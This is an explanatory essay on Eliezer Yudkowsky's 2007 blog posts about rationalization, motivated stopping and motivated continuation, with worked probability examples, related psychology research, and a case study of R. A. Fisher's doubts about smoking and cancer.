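# Yudkowsky's essays on rationalization: "The Bottom Line", motivated stopping and motivated continuation

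## What are these essays, and what ideas do they build on?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what a person wants to be true rather than by the evidence alone. Psychologists have studied it for decades. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about it for a general audience in a series of short blog posts, and the rationalist community still uses five of them to teach the subject.

Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The rationalists, a loose movement that gathered around his posts, use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to reason better. Scott Alexander, another well-known rationalist writer, calls Yudkowsky "certainly the founder of the community" in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*.

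Yudkowsky published the five essays in 2007, the last four within a single month. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (4 April) warns that people who learn a list of biases may use it only against arguments they dislike, and so end up reasoning worse than before. *The Bottom Line* (28 September) uses an example with two boxes, a diamond and a hired persuader to argue that a conclusion is only as good as the process that actually picked it, and that arguments added later cannot improve it. In *Rationalization* (30 September), Yudkowsky contrasts working forward from evidence to a conclusion with working backward from a conclusion to evidence, and complains that the backward procedure has no right to a name so close to "rationality". *The Meditation on Curiosity* (6 October) argues that people who question their beliefs out of duty tend to finish with the beliefs they started with, so nothing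 really replaces wanting to know. It also contains the Litany of Tarski, a formula for reminding oneself to want to believe a claim if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is false. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (28 October) adds that the decision to stop or continue looking for evidence is as open to bias as the looking itself.

Yudkowsky was writing quickly. LessWrong's archive lists thirty posts by him for October 2007. Essays written at this pace are short. Each runs to a few pages, makes one point, cites few sources, and builds on what he had posted earlier that week. "Rationalization", for example, opens by retelling "The Bottom Line". The evidence is thin by the standards of a journal article, so the essays are probably best read as arguments that draw on some psychology.

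### From a daily blog to a set text

The essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, where Yudkowsky wrote regularly. In 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a community forum, and took his old posts with him. According to LessWrong, he had posted daily for two years. Readers call these posts the Sequences because he arranged them in series, each on a common theme. An edited selection of the posts from 2006 to 2009 became the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), which the Alignment Forum, a sister site, describes as six books in twenty-six sections.

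One of those sections, *Against Rationalization*, holds fourteen essays, including four of the five. "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People" comes first, so a reader of the book meets its warning before most of the tools. "The Meditation on Curiosity" is in "Letting Go", a section on giving up beliefs. The split is a little unfortunate, because the curiosity essay already uses the phrase "motivated stopping" and describes the same failure as "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation", though in terms of mood rather than search.

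LessWrong users have periodically returned to the essays since. In 2011 they reran the Sequences in their original order, with a new discussion thread for each post. The series included reruns of *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* and *The Meditation on Curiosity*, and it reached "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation" on 10 October. In 2015 a group worked through the ebook section by section and reached "Against Rationalization" on 12 August. One participant in that session of the *Rationality Reading Group* (2015) used the essay's title as a verb, asking whether anyone had managed "not to Bottom Line" in everyday thinking. The same participant found the habit very hard to break, and more often useful than harmful.

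A user called dspeyer (2020) wrote a sequel, *Against Rationalization II*, to continue where Yudkowsky had stopped and concentrate on techniques: warning signs, ways to avoid depending on a suspect chain of logic, tests for a suspect chain that can't be avoided, and what to do when one disagrees with the experts. In the recap that ends the series, from January 2020, dspeyer hopes that a third author will write part three.

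By July 2022 LessWrong had also condensed the Sequences into a selection of fifty essays, the *Sequence Highlights*, which takes about eight hours to read. Its introduction calls the Sequences the site's "foundational texts". The selection includes "The Bottom Line", "Rationalization", "The Meditation on Curiosity" and "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People". Akash, who had moved to Berkeley a few months earlier and kept hearing people refer to the posts, read the selection and summarised each essay. Berkeley also has a reading group that meets in person at a venue called Lighthaven. *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #37 (Tuesday 6/10)* (2025) invites both newcomers and people who want a refresher to do about twenty minutes of reading beforehand, then discuss it in random groups. The session numbers imply almost weekly meetings from then until session 82, on 12 May 2026, whose announcement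 links to "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation", by then nearly nineteen years old.

All of this is evidence that people used the essays, and most of those people already liked them. Nobody in these groups measured whether readers came to reason better. The five essays have also drawn unequal attention. In LessWrong's archive, the curiosity essay has 186 points and 101 comments, while the essay on stopping and continuing has 94 points and eight comments.

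### The psychology

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review article, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning". None of Yudkowsky's five essays cites Kunda, but the research he does cite belongs to the work that followed her article. Kunda distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

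Kunda thought that a directional goal does not let people believe whatever they please, because they also want to look reasonable, to themselves as much as to others. They search their memories and the available facts for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they tend to give up the conclusion if they cannot build one. In one of Kunda's experiments, subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, and men showed no such difference. The women who drank a lot had evaluated the article rather than ignored it, but their judgement was biased.

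Kunda's account helps explain why the people Yudkowsky writes about, who have already made up their minds, bother with arguments at all. She argues that they need the arguments because without them the belief would feel like a wish.

Yudkowsky took a description of how the leaning works from Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell. People hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard than welcome ones, and they do it by changing the question. In Yudkowsky's wording, a motivated skeptic asks whether the evidence compels belief, and a motivated credulist asks whether it allows belief. The switch is hard to catch because a person can answer either question honestly, and any dishonesty lies in the choice of question.

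Gilovich's distinction covers evidence that a person already has. For evidence still to be collected, Yudkowsky drew on the "fast and frugal" school, psychologists who study the simple rules by which people decide with limited time and knowledge. He credited them with noticing that experimenters usually give their subjects a set of options, whereas in life people must come up with the options themselves. People must also gather their own evidence, which takes time and money, so at some point they have to stop. Yudkowsky suggested, by analogy with Gilovich, that motives also bias the decision about when to stop, but he reported no experiment of his own. "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People" relies more directly on laboratory work, reported in a 2006 paper by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge.

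Much of the psychology that excited bloggers in 2007 has since been discredited. Many of the famous priming results, which Yudkowsky also wrote about that October, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The essays on rationalization are less vulnerable to this problem because they rely mostly on probability theory.

### The probability

One example covers what the essays assume. A buyer is about to view an old house and knows that 25 in every 100 such houses have a damp cellar. Before opening the door, the buyer should put the chance of damp at 25%, which is called the prior. A musty smell turns up in 60% of the damp houses and, because old carpets smell, in 20% of the dry ones. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the smell, it is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

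The buyer walks in and notices the smell. Of the 25 damp houses, 15 smell. Of the 75 dry houses, 15 also smell. Half of the smelly houses are damp, so the chance of damp has risen from 25% to 50%, which is the posterior. Working in odds is quicker. Akash's notes give the rule that the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, odds of 1 to 3 multiplied by 3 give 3 to 3, or even odds.

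If the house instead has no smell, it could be any of ten damp houses or sixty dry ones, so the chance of damp drops to one in seven, about 14%. The absence of a smell is evidence too, with a likelihood ratio of 40 to 80, or one half.

Put the two cases together and a constraint appears. Standing on the doorstep, the buyer has a 30% chance of ending up at 50% and a 70% chance of ending up at about 14%. The average of those two posteriors, weighted by their chances, is 15% plus 10%, or 25%, exactly where the buyer began. In general:

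P(damp) = P(damp | smell) × P(smell) + P(damp | no smell) × P(no smell)

The numbers had to match because the first product on the right counts the damp houses that smell, the second counts the damp houses that don't, and together these are all the damp houses. Yudkowsky calls the rule conservation of expected evidence. The average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, must equal that person's present belief. Anyone who expects an inquiry to make them surer, whatever it finds, has broken this rule. As Yudkowsky writes in *Rationalization*, "If you know your destination, you are already there." Either that person should already be surer, or the inquiry is for show.

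His advice in *The Meditation on Curiosity* is slightly less exact than the rule. He writes that someone who is 70% confident in a belief should be as ready to drop to 69% as to rise to 71%. That holds when the steps up and down are the same size. In the house example, a fall is more than twice as likely as a rise, but the fall is 11 points and the rise is 25. People can therefore reasonably expect that the next piece of evidence will probably favour their view, as long as contrary evidence would lower their confidence by correspondingly more, so a string of small confirmations doesn't prove that they are biased.

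The same example shows what goes wrong with Gilovich's pair of questions. Given the smell, the chance of damp is 50%. A buyer who loves the house asks whether the smell compels a belief in damp, and concludes that it doesn't, while a buyer who wants to get out of the deal asks whether it allows that belief, and concludes that it does. They form opposite opinions from the same evidence, even though both would do the same calculation if pressed. A low prior is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a claim, but disliking the claim is not. A claim that starts at 25% needs a likelihood ratio of 57 to reach 95%, while one that starts at even odds needs only 19.

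### How much was new

In *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia* (September 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, looked for academic work related to the Sequences. He worried that readers would think the ideas were stranger and more original than they were. He linked "Rationalization", "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation" and "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People" to the standard literature on heuristics and biases, the research tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Gilovich. He referred readers to any textbook on Bayesian probability for conservation of expected evidence.

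Yudkowsky objected to Muehlhauser's post at length in the comments, chiefly over his own philosophy and decision theory, where he thought Muehlhauser had mistaken similar conclusions for the same work. He agreed that his material on biases was not original and said he had never presented it as original, so the two men did not disagree much about the essays on rationalization. After a reader said on Twitter that the Sequences were mostly unoriginal, Muehlhauser added a line to the post saying that most of their content probably was original.

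Muehlhauser's classification doesn't quite fit "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation", because Yudkowsky presented that pair of biases as his own extension of Gilovich's work. A commenter on the post pointed him to a related earlier book, *Do the Right Thing* (1991), in which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald discuss how a reasoner with limited time should spend it. Yudkowsky contributed the part about hidden motives.

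"The Bottom Line" is not on Muehlhauser's list, but he called the list preliminary, so the omission proves little. The essay combines two fairly familiar ideas, a directional goal from psychology and a likelihood ratio from probability theory, and the combination is more distinctive than either idea alone. Yudkowsky treats a written conclusion as a physical thing in the world, like a musty smell, and asks how much more often it would appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

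## Why can later arguments not improve a conclusion already chosen?

"The Bottom Line" describes an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. The boxes carry various signs, none of them fully reliable. For instance, a box with a diamond is more likely than an empty one to have a blue stamp, and perhaps no box with a diamond is ever shiny. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the foot of a sheet of paper, then fills the lines above with signs that favour B, leaving out every sign that favours A.

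The written sentence is evidence about what caused the arguer to write it, which was the auction. Suppose B's owner is richer and would win 70% of such auctions wherever the diamond was. The arguer would then write the sentence 70% of the time whether the diamond was in A or B. The sentence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a buyer who began at even odds should stay there.

The arguer then fills in the lines above the conclusion. In a thousand such auctions, B's owner wins 700, and in about 350 of those the diamond is in A. That number stays the same whether the arguer writes two reasons or twenty, because adding reasons changes neither the last line nor what is in the boxes. Yudkowsky uses parallel worlds instead of repeated auctions, but the argument does not depend on the physics.

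The ratio need not be 1. Yudkowsky allows that owners who think they have a good case may be keener to hire an arguer, or that owners who fear they have a bad one may bid more. If the diamond's owner wins 60% of auctions, the sentence has a ratio of 1.5, and the buyer should raise the probability that the named box holds the diamond to 60%. If owners of empty boxes win 60%, the buyer should lower it to 40%. In both cases, the auction determines the probability before the arguer writes any reasons.

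Yudkowsky's contrasting figure, the curious inquirer, lists all the signs on both boxes, works out a probability, and then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. The number is informative because different signs would have led to a different one. If the inquirer is well calibrated, B holds the diamond in 85 of every 100 cases in which the inquirer writes "85%". For a buyer who started at even odds, the number is evidence for B with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6.

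Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with how people reason in their own heads. A driver hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons to think the car is fine. Even if some of those reasons are good, the driver had already decided by the rule "Never repair anything expensive", which gives the same answer whether the brakes are worn out or just dusty. The driver's chance of surviving depends on how good that rule is. Yudkowsky doesn't say the rule must be bad, and it might work well for a broken car stereo.

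*Rationalization* describes a forward procedure, in which an inquirer starts without knowing the conclusion, and a backward one, in which an arguer starts with the conclusion and has to work out which signs to list above it. The arguer may be as good at probability theory as the inquirer. But improving a belief means changing it, so a procedure that holds the belief fixed can't improve it, however many other people it persuades.

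### What a listener can still learn

How far to trust the arguer's conclusion is a separate question from what a buyer can learn from the arguer's facts, which are true. The parable makes the two easy to confuse. Yudkowsky (2007) took up the second question a day later, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. He supposed that the buyer can't inspect the boxes and that the arguer may leave things out but may not lie. The buyer then has filtered evidence, meaning true evidence that someone has selected before passing it on. Given enough signs for the arguer to choose from, a buyer who took each fact at full value would end up believing whatever the arguer liked.

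He answers that the buyer should update on both the fact the speaker mentioned and the speaker's rule for choosing what to mention. He illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the best choice depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

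The boxes work the same way. Suppose they carry ten independent signs, each of which points to the right box 60% of the time, and the buyer starts at even odds. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The arguer shows only the four signs that favour B. A buyer who takes them at face value multiplies 1.5 by itself four times and gets odds of about 5 to 1, or an 84% probability that B is the right box. A buyer who knows that there were ten signs infers that the other six favour A. Four signs on each side cancel out, which leaves two against B and a probability of 31%. If the arguer shows six signs instead, the first buyer arrives at 92% and the second at 69%.

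Nothing this arguer does can lower the first buyer's confidence in B, which breaks the rule of conservation of expected evidence. The error is also large. When box B is empty, the arguer can still show four or more signs about 62% of the time, which leaves the first buyer at least 84% sure that B holds the diamond.

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) would call the first buyer's figure a "naive belief", the belief of someone who assumes that the sender has disclosed every result. Such a person need not be careless, since the receiver in the model of *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) weighs every displayed item correctly and goes wrong only by ignoring how the advocates chose the items.

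A buyer who does allow for the selection should change their mind twice during the speech. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky explained that belief in B should rise with each new point, since each rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer, and then drop sharply at the word "Therefore", which rules out any more. The ten signs give figures for this:

| Signs shown for B | Buyer who takes them at face value | Buyer who knows of ten signs, while the arguer may still go on | The same buyer, once the arguer stops |
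|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 60% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% | 50% |
| 6 | 92% | 79% | 69% |

The last drop happens only because the arguer chose to stop. A commenter called g imagined lightning striking the arguer just after the opening sentence, and concluded that the buyer's estimate should stay at almost exactly 50%. If the lightning struck after the fourth sign, the estimate should stay at 60%.

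The informed buyer in the example knows that there are exactly ten signs, but real listeners seldom know how much a speaker has left out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies this situation. A buyer who sees four signs, and thinks it equally likely that there were four or ten in all, should give box B a probability of about 47%. So four true facts in favour of box B can justify a probability of 84%, 47% or 31%, depending on what the buyer knows about the signs that the arguer didn't show.

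### The campaign manager

*A Rational Argument* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies the problem to an election. A campaign manager wants to build an impeccable rational case that Mortimer Q. Snodgrass should be mayor of Hadleyburg, using only true and relevant facts. Yudkowsky replies that this can't be done. The local newspaper sent every candidate sixteen questions, but a meteorite destroyed its offices before it could print the answers. Snodgrass compares well with his opponents on every question except number 11, which asks whether he is or has ever been a supervillain. The manager is tempted to publish only the other fifteen answers.

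Leaving out question 11 is plainly misleading, but Yudkowsky thinks the manager had already gone wrong by checking whether the answers were favourable before deciding whether to publish them. The honest procedure he recommends is to use a checklist to compare the candidates before taking any job, offer to work for the winner, and print the checklist as campaign literature.

That standard is strict, and it is a better test of the manager's honesty than of what voters can learn. If the manager publishes all sixteen answers, voters can weigh them as they would have in the newspaper, whatever the manager's reasons. The harm comes from the documents that the manager looked at and withheld.

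### Proofs, motives and first impressions

A mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem also writes the bottom line first, and nobody thinks less of the proof. James Bach made this point in the comments on "A Rational Argument", and a later reader asked why it shouldn't hold for evidence too. A valid proof settles the matter whatever it leaves out, because a false theorem can't have a valid proof. But four signs in favour of box B don't settle the matter, because six others that were left out may point the other way.

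Even with proofs, a listener can learn something from the search. Another reader imagined Bob, who is known to want a certain theorem to be true. His listeners should be certain of the theorem if he finds a proof, but should believe it a little less than before if he looks hard and doesn't find one.

Bach also complained that rejecting an argument because its author went looking for it is *ad hominem*, attacking the person instead of the argument. Yudkowsky had already agreed in part: "Valid evidence is valid, whatever the motives of the one who cites it". Robin Hanson replied that no axiom of reasoning makes an argument's persuasiveness independent of the process that produced it. Yudkowsky added that, depending on the process, listeners may have to infer evidence they haven't seen. A speaker's motive can therefore suggest that evidence is missing, but it doesn't weaken the stated facts.

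Someone who has already seen the other side's evidence has no reason to dismiss an argument because of the arguer's motive. A buyer who has examined only six of the ten signs, and found that all six favour A, gives box B an 8% chance. If the arguer then shows that the other four favour B, the buyer should raise that to 31%, even though the arguer was paid to argue for B. Yudkowsky warned against using his essay to dismiss such evidence, because that would make it a Fully General Counterargument, an objection that anyone can raise against any conclusion. He noted that people who are annoyed by an argument usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume that further ones are hidden.

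The LessWrong user gRR objected in *Against the Bottom Line* (2012) that, in their own reasoning, the conclusion always comes before the argument. First an intuition arrives, by a process mostly closed to introspection. Then gRR looks for reasoning that supports it, checks that reasoning, and changes or discards whatever fails. On this account, bias causes harm during the checking, when gRR stops too soon (motivated stopping) or repairs arguments only for the favoured side.

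One commenter replied that if a person sometimes rejects a conclusion after looking at the arguments, it was never a bottom line, because the process of choosing it hadn't finished. gRR accepted this but later complained that such readings threw away the essay's literal meaning. Another commenter gave an example of an unfinished choice. Faced with a hard decision, this person picked an option more or less at random and spent hours defending it against imaginary relatives and colleagues. The commenter switched to the other option because it was easier to defend.

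The reply preserves Yudkowsky's argument but makes it less dramatic. If the bottom line is defined as wherever the thinking ends, it is more or less trivial that no later argument can improve it. What matters in practice is how often checking overturns the first guess. When asked how often the intuitions turned out to be faulty, gRR answered "Too frequently for comfort", which suggests that gRR's checking catches some errors. Someone whose checking has never overturned a first guess has much more reason to worry.

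### Arguing with opponents

gRR's description comes close to a theory that two cognitive scientists had published the year before. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments between people. On their view, someone who looks only for support for their own side is using reasoning for its normal purpose. They expect the bias when people produce arguments, and much less of it when people who want to be well informed judge the arguments of others.

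Their most striking evidence comes from a card puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Solvers must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is E and 7, but people tend to choose E and 4, the cards the rule mentions. About 10% of people get it right alone, but in groups the figure reached 80%. In the transcripts, most of the others changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to the cleverest member.

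Mercier and Sperber conclude that when people disagree but share an interest in the truth, one-sided searching is an efficient division of labour. Each member looks for the best case for one answer, and the others test it. When everyone already agrees, discussion tends to strengthen the shared opinion. They also report that teaching critical thinking to individuals has not worked very well. The card puzzle is a favourable case for group discussion, though, because a member who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the rest. In that respect it is more like a theorem than like the question of where the diamond is. The arguer at the auction also differs from the group members because he has no interest in the truth.

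Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He writes in *Rationalization* that two people with opposite biases, a prosecutor and a defender, are easier to find than one person with none. He also grants that a scientist's pride in a pet hypothesis drives science forward, though he would prefer the scientist to design the experiment out of curiosity. He thinks that with two boxes, a pair of opposed arguers is almost as good as one curious inquirer. The example of the ten signs supports this: A's arguer would show the six signs that B's arguer left out, and the buyer would reach 31% without knowing in advance how many signs there were. But he doubts that this works as well for questions with many sides, or for deep ones whose answers neither party has thought of.

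Mercier and Sperber disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about the remedy. They would have a biased reasoner argue with people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants the reasoner to correct the bias alone, which is harder, but the driver with the squealing brakes may have nobody to argue with.

### Misleading people with true statements

All of this assumes that listeners know roughly how a speaker chooses what to say. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack M. Davis (2019) examined what happens when they are wrong. Davis used a coin from "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?" that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips however they landed, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%.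 If the reporter mentions all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. A listener who assumes the wrong rule is therefore badly misled, even though the report is true.

Davis was more worried about whole communities than about single arguers. In Davis's model, nine facts bear on a decision, three each of blue, green and grey, and people in a Green city punish anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones. Green partisans report only the green and grey facts. Honest but cautious people each add one blue fact, and since they don't all choose the same one, all three blue facts get into the discussion, each a third as often as the others. On Davis's measure of how evenly the facts get heard, a city without punishment scores 3.17, the cautious people 3.03 and the partisans 2.58. Davis warns that the assumptions are invented, so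 the ranking matters more than the sizes of the gaps.

Three months later, Davis linked back to *A Rational Argument* in a post on why stricter rules about what counts as lying help less than people might expect. A rule against false statements would not have stopped the clever arguer, who said nothing false about the signs.

According to *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, it helps if speakers are open about their filter where they safely can be. Davis's slogan for this is "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". If the arguer for box B announced at the start, "There are ten signs, and I shall show you only the ones I like," the buyer would see four, infer the other six, and arrive at 31%, the same figure as someone who had inspected both boxes.

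## When is a decision to stop or continue looking for evidence suspect?

The clever arguer has already seen the signs and hides some of them. People reasoning alone can mislead themselves without hiding anything, by choosing when to stop looking. Yudkowsky's example in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* is house-hunting. A buyer sees one house, then another, reconsiders how much a short commute matters, picks the next house to visit, and at some point decides to stop, rather than touring a fixed list of ten houses before choosing.

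Psychologists who study simple heuristics had described searches like this, and Yudkowsky added the role of motive. Motivated stopping is ending a search for evidence or options because the current answer is welcome, and motivated continuation is prolonging one because the current answer is unwelcome. For example, a buyer might stop after the first house because they have fallen for it, or keep viewing houses because they secretly dread moving.

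Both decisions feel reasonable to the person making them, so Yudkowsky's warning signs depend on how hard the missing evidence is to get. He suspects motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable answer without doing plenty of quick, easy checks, such as visiting a website, considering the reply to an obvious counter-argument, or spending five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option. He suspects motivated continuation when the evidence favors an unwelcome answer and someone puts off doing anything uncomfortable until they have more evidence, which is hard to get and won't be available soon. He doesn't suspect someone who plans to look the answer up in the next half hour.

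These tests are useful because they don't require anyone to inspect their own motives. But they can wrongly flag a decision as motivated, since people also stop early because they are tired, and sometimes the only evidence that would decide a question really is expensive.

Yudkowsky followed the essay three days later with "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation". He had just asked readers whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Many questioned the dilemma instead of answering it. Yudkowsky predicted that, for a fraction of a second, their thoughts had first moved towards an uncomfortable answer. The summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] A Case Study of Motivated Continuation* advises people whose options are all uncomfortable to choose one anyway. A commenter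 there, Shmi, admitted to having that first reaction but still rejected torture after much more thought, lacking enough confidence in the argument for torture to act on it.

Delay is weak evidence of a motive here, since an imaginary dilemma has no deadline and nobody is harmed while readers think. A stronger sign, which one reader noticed, is that many people had speculated about the knock-on effects of the dust specks but nobody had asked what it would cost to train and equip the torturers. Someone who just wanted a fuller picture would have looked for complications on both sides.

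### Fisher and the cigarettes

The essay's main case is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who denied that anyone had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll had compared about 1,500 lung-cancer patients with a similar number of other hospital patients, and found more cigarette smokers, especially heavy ones, among those with cancer. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, accepted this association but denied that it showed causation. He pointed out that Britain had many divorces in years when it imported many apples, yet nobody concluded that the apples caused the divorces. Experimenters rule out non-causal explanations by assigning treatments at random, but no one could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

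Fisher offered two other explanations. The slight inflammation that precedes a cancer might lead people to smoke for comfort, or some genes might incline people both to smoke and to get cancer, which he thought more likely. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, reported that 24% of identical male twin pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of fraternal pairs. He also stressed that if smoke in the lungs caused cancer, inhalers should have been over-represented among Hill and Doll's cancer patients. By his calculation, there were 399 male inhalers with cancer, fewer than the 445 or so expected from the rate among non-inhalers.

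Fisher even accused his opponents of something very like motivated stopping. Hill and Doll had asked the hospital patients whether they inhaled, then left the question out of a later survey that some 40,000 doctors answered. Fisher supposed that they had come to find the subject "distasteful". Few kinds of evidence take less effort to gather than one more answer on a form, so his complaint meets Yudkowsky's test fairly well.

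Fisher's own requests fit motivated continuation less well. He asked for the facts about inhaling, which he said would cost rather little, and for a genetic comparison of smokers and non-smokers, which he thought would be harder but well within existing methods. Someone trying to delay a conclusion would have asked for something slower. His treatment of the evidence he already had is easier to fault. He had read that nineteen investigations agreed with Hill, and dismissed them as repetitions. Heavy smokers had a higher risk than light smokers, and people who had quit had a lower one, but Fisher treated both facts as restatements of the original association.

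Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959, in "Smoking and Lung Cancer", that if a gene alone explained this, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even that might not be enough. Suppose that 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk by 20. Smokers' risk would then be 9.55 times that of a person without the gene, and non-smokers' risk 1.95 times, so smokers would get lung cancer only about five times as often. Fisher's twin data suggest that genes have some influence on smoking, but not that the gap is this large or that the same genes cause cancer.

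Yudkowsky writes that Fisher testified to Congress that "Correlation is not causation". He gives no source, and the testimony is doubtful. The words appear in Fisher's 1958 lecture. Fisher's 1959 pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, collects his letters to journals, two lectures and a note on inhaling, but no testimony. He could have testified after it was published, though he died in 1962, which leaves little time.

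Fisher's consultancy is better documented. On 8 July 1957, two days after the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from him on smoking, a minister told Parliament that Fisher was "one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee" (Hansard 1957). In *When Genius Errs* (1991), Stolley lists that work among several possible influences on Fisher, along with personal and professional conflicts and his own smoking. Stolley also faults him for being unwilling to examine all the available data and for drawing conclusions prematurely, which sounds more like stopping too soon than searching too long.

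None of this shows that the money changed Fisher's mind. He had spent his career on randomised experiments and genetics, the two subjects his argument rests on, and might have written the same letters unpaid. To judge the motive's effect, we would need to know how often statisticians with similar training but no tobacco money took the same position. Fisher said many statisticians he knew were sceptical too. Yudkowsky says only "maybe", and Cornfield's arithmetic is correct whatever Fisher's reasons were.

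The cigarette companies are a clearer example of calling for more evidence to avoid acting on the evidence they had. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, six American manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 as part of a strategy of endless research in place of action. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* reproduces a passage from a 1963 *New Yorker* article in which a defender of the industry approves of its view that "nothing could or should be done until the facts were in". By then the committee had been working for about ten years. This was probably deliberate policy, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with people who deceive themselves, but an outside observer would see the same delay in both cases.

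### What a lower bar for good news does

The effect of biased stopping is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that someone starts at even odds and checks signs one at a time, each right 60% of the time, like those on the boxes. They accept the welcome answer as soon as the signs for it outnumber the signs against it by three, but hold out for a lead of eight before accepting the unwelcome one. Each sign multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a lead of three justifies 77% confidence and a lead of eight justifies 96%. In a thousand such searches, half of them with the welcome answer true, the results are roughly these:

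| | Welcome answer true | Welcome answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the welcome answer | 486 | 144 |
| Person accepts the unwelcome answer | 14 | 356 |

The person wrongly accepts the welcome answer in 29% of the cases where it is false, but the unwelcome answer in only 3% of the cases where that is false. Yet of the 630 times they accept the welcome answer, they are right 486 times, or 77%, which matches their confidence. Their decision to stop adds no information because they have seen and counted every sign so far, whereas the arguer's decision to stop gave the buyer information about signs that only the arguer had seen.

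Someone still more biased might refuse to accept the unwelcome answer and keep checking until the welcome one leads by three. If the welcome answer is false, it reaches that lead only about 30% of the time, however long they wait. "Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion" (Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, 1996) proves more generally that, under the ordinary rules of probability, nobody can design an experiment, stopping rule included, that is certain to raise their confidence in a chosen hypothesis. This result can fail if one relaxes a technical rule about adding up infinitely many probabilities.

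This may surprise anyone who has learned that researchers must fix the size of an experiment in advance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised that rule for tests of psychic powers, where a tester could wait for a lucky streak and stop. This is a real danger with standard significance tests, because a tester who checks after every trial and keeps going long enough will eventually get a "significant" result from pure chance. Another commenter's favourite case was Lazzarini, who estimated pi by dropping needles on a ruled surface and got six decimal places, apparently by working in batches and stopping when the total came out just right. A few thousand needles can't fix pi much beyond its first decimal place, and a reader with the full counts could work that out. As a comment in the 2011 rerun thread for *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* points out, it matters whether people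 know the data or only know that the data passed a test.

Some of the harm comes from treating 77% as settled. If the person in the example kept checking until either answer led by eight, they would change their mind about one time in five. They also put some of their effort in the wrong place. They check about 19 signs on average and get 84% of cases right, while someone who stops at a lead of five in either direction checks about the same number and gets 88% right.

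Ignoring evidence does far more damage. Suppose the person finds an excuse to ignore half of the unwelcome signs. When the welcome answer is false, 40% of signs still favour it and only 30% now count against it, so the tally drifts towards the welcome answer. They wrongly accept it 94% of the time instead of 29%. By their count, they should still be 77% confident, but the right figure is about 52%, barely above the 50% they began with.

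### Experiments on stopping

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiment on this in 1992. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts, they told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to decide that the test was finished, and were more likely to repeat it.

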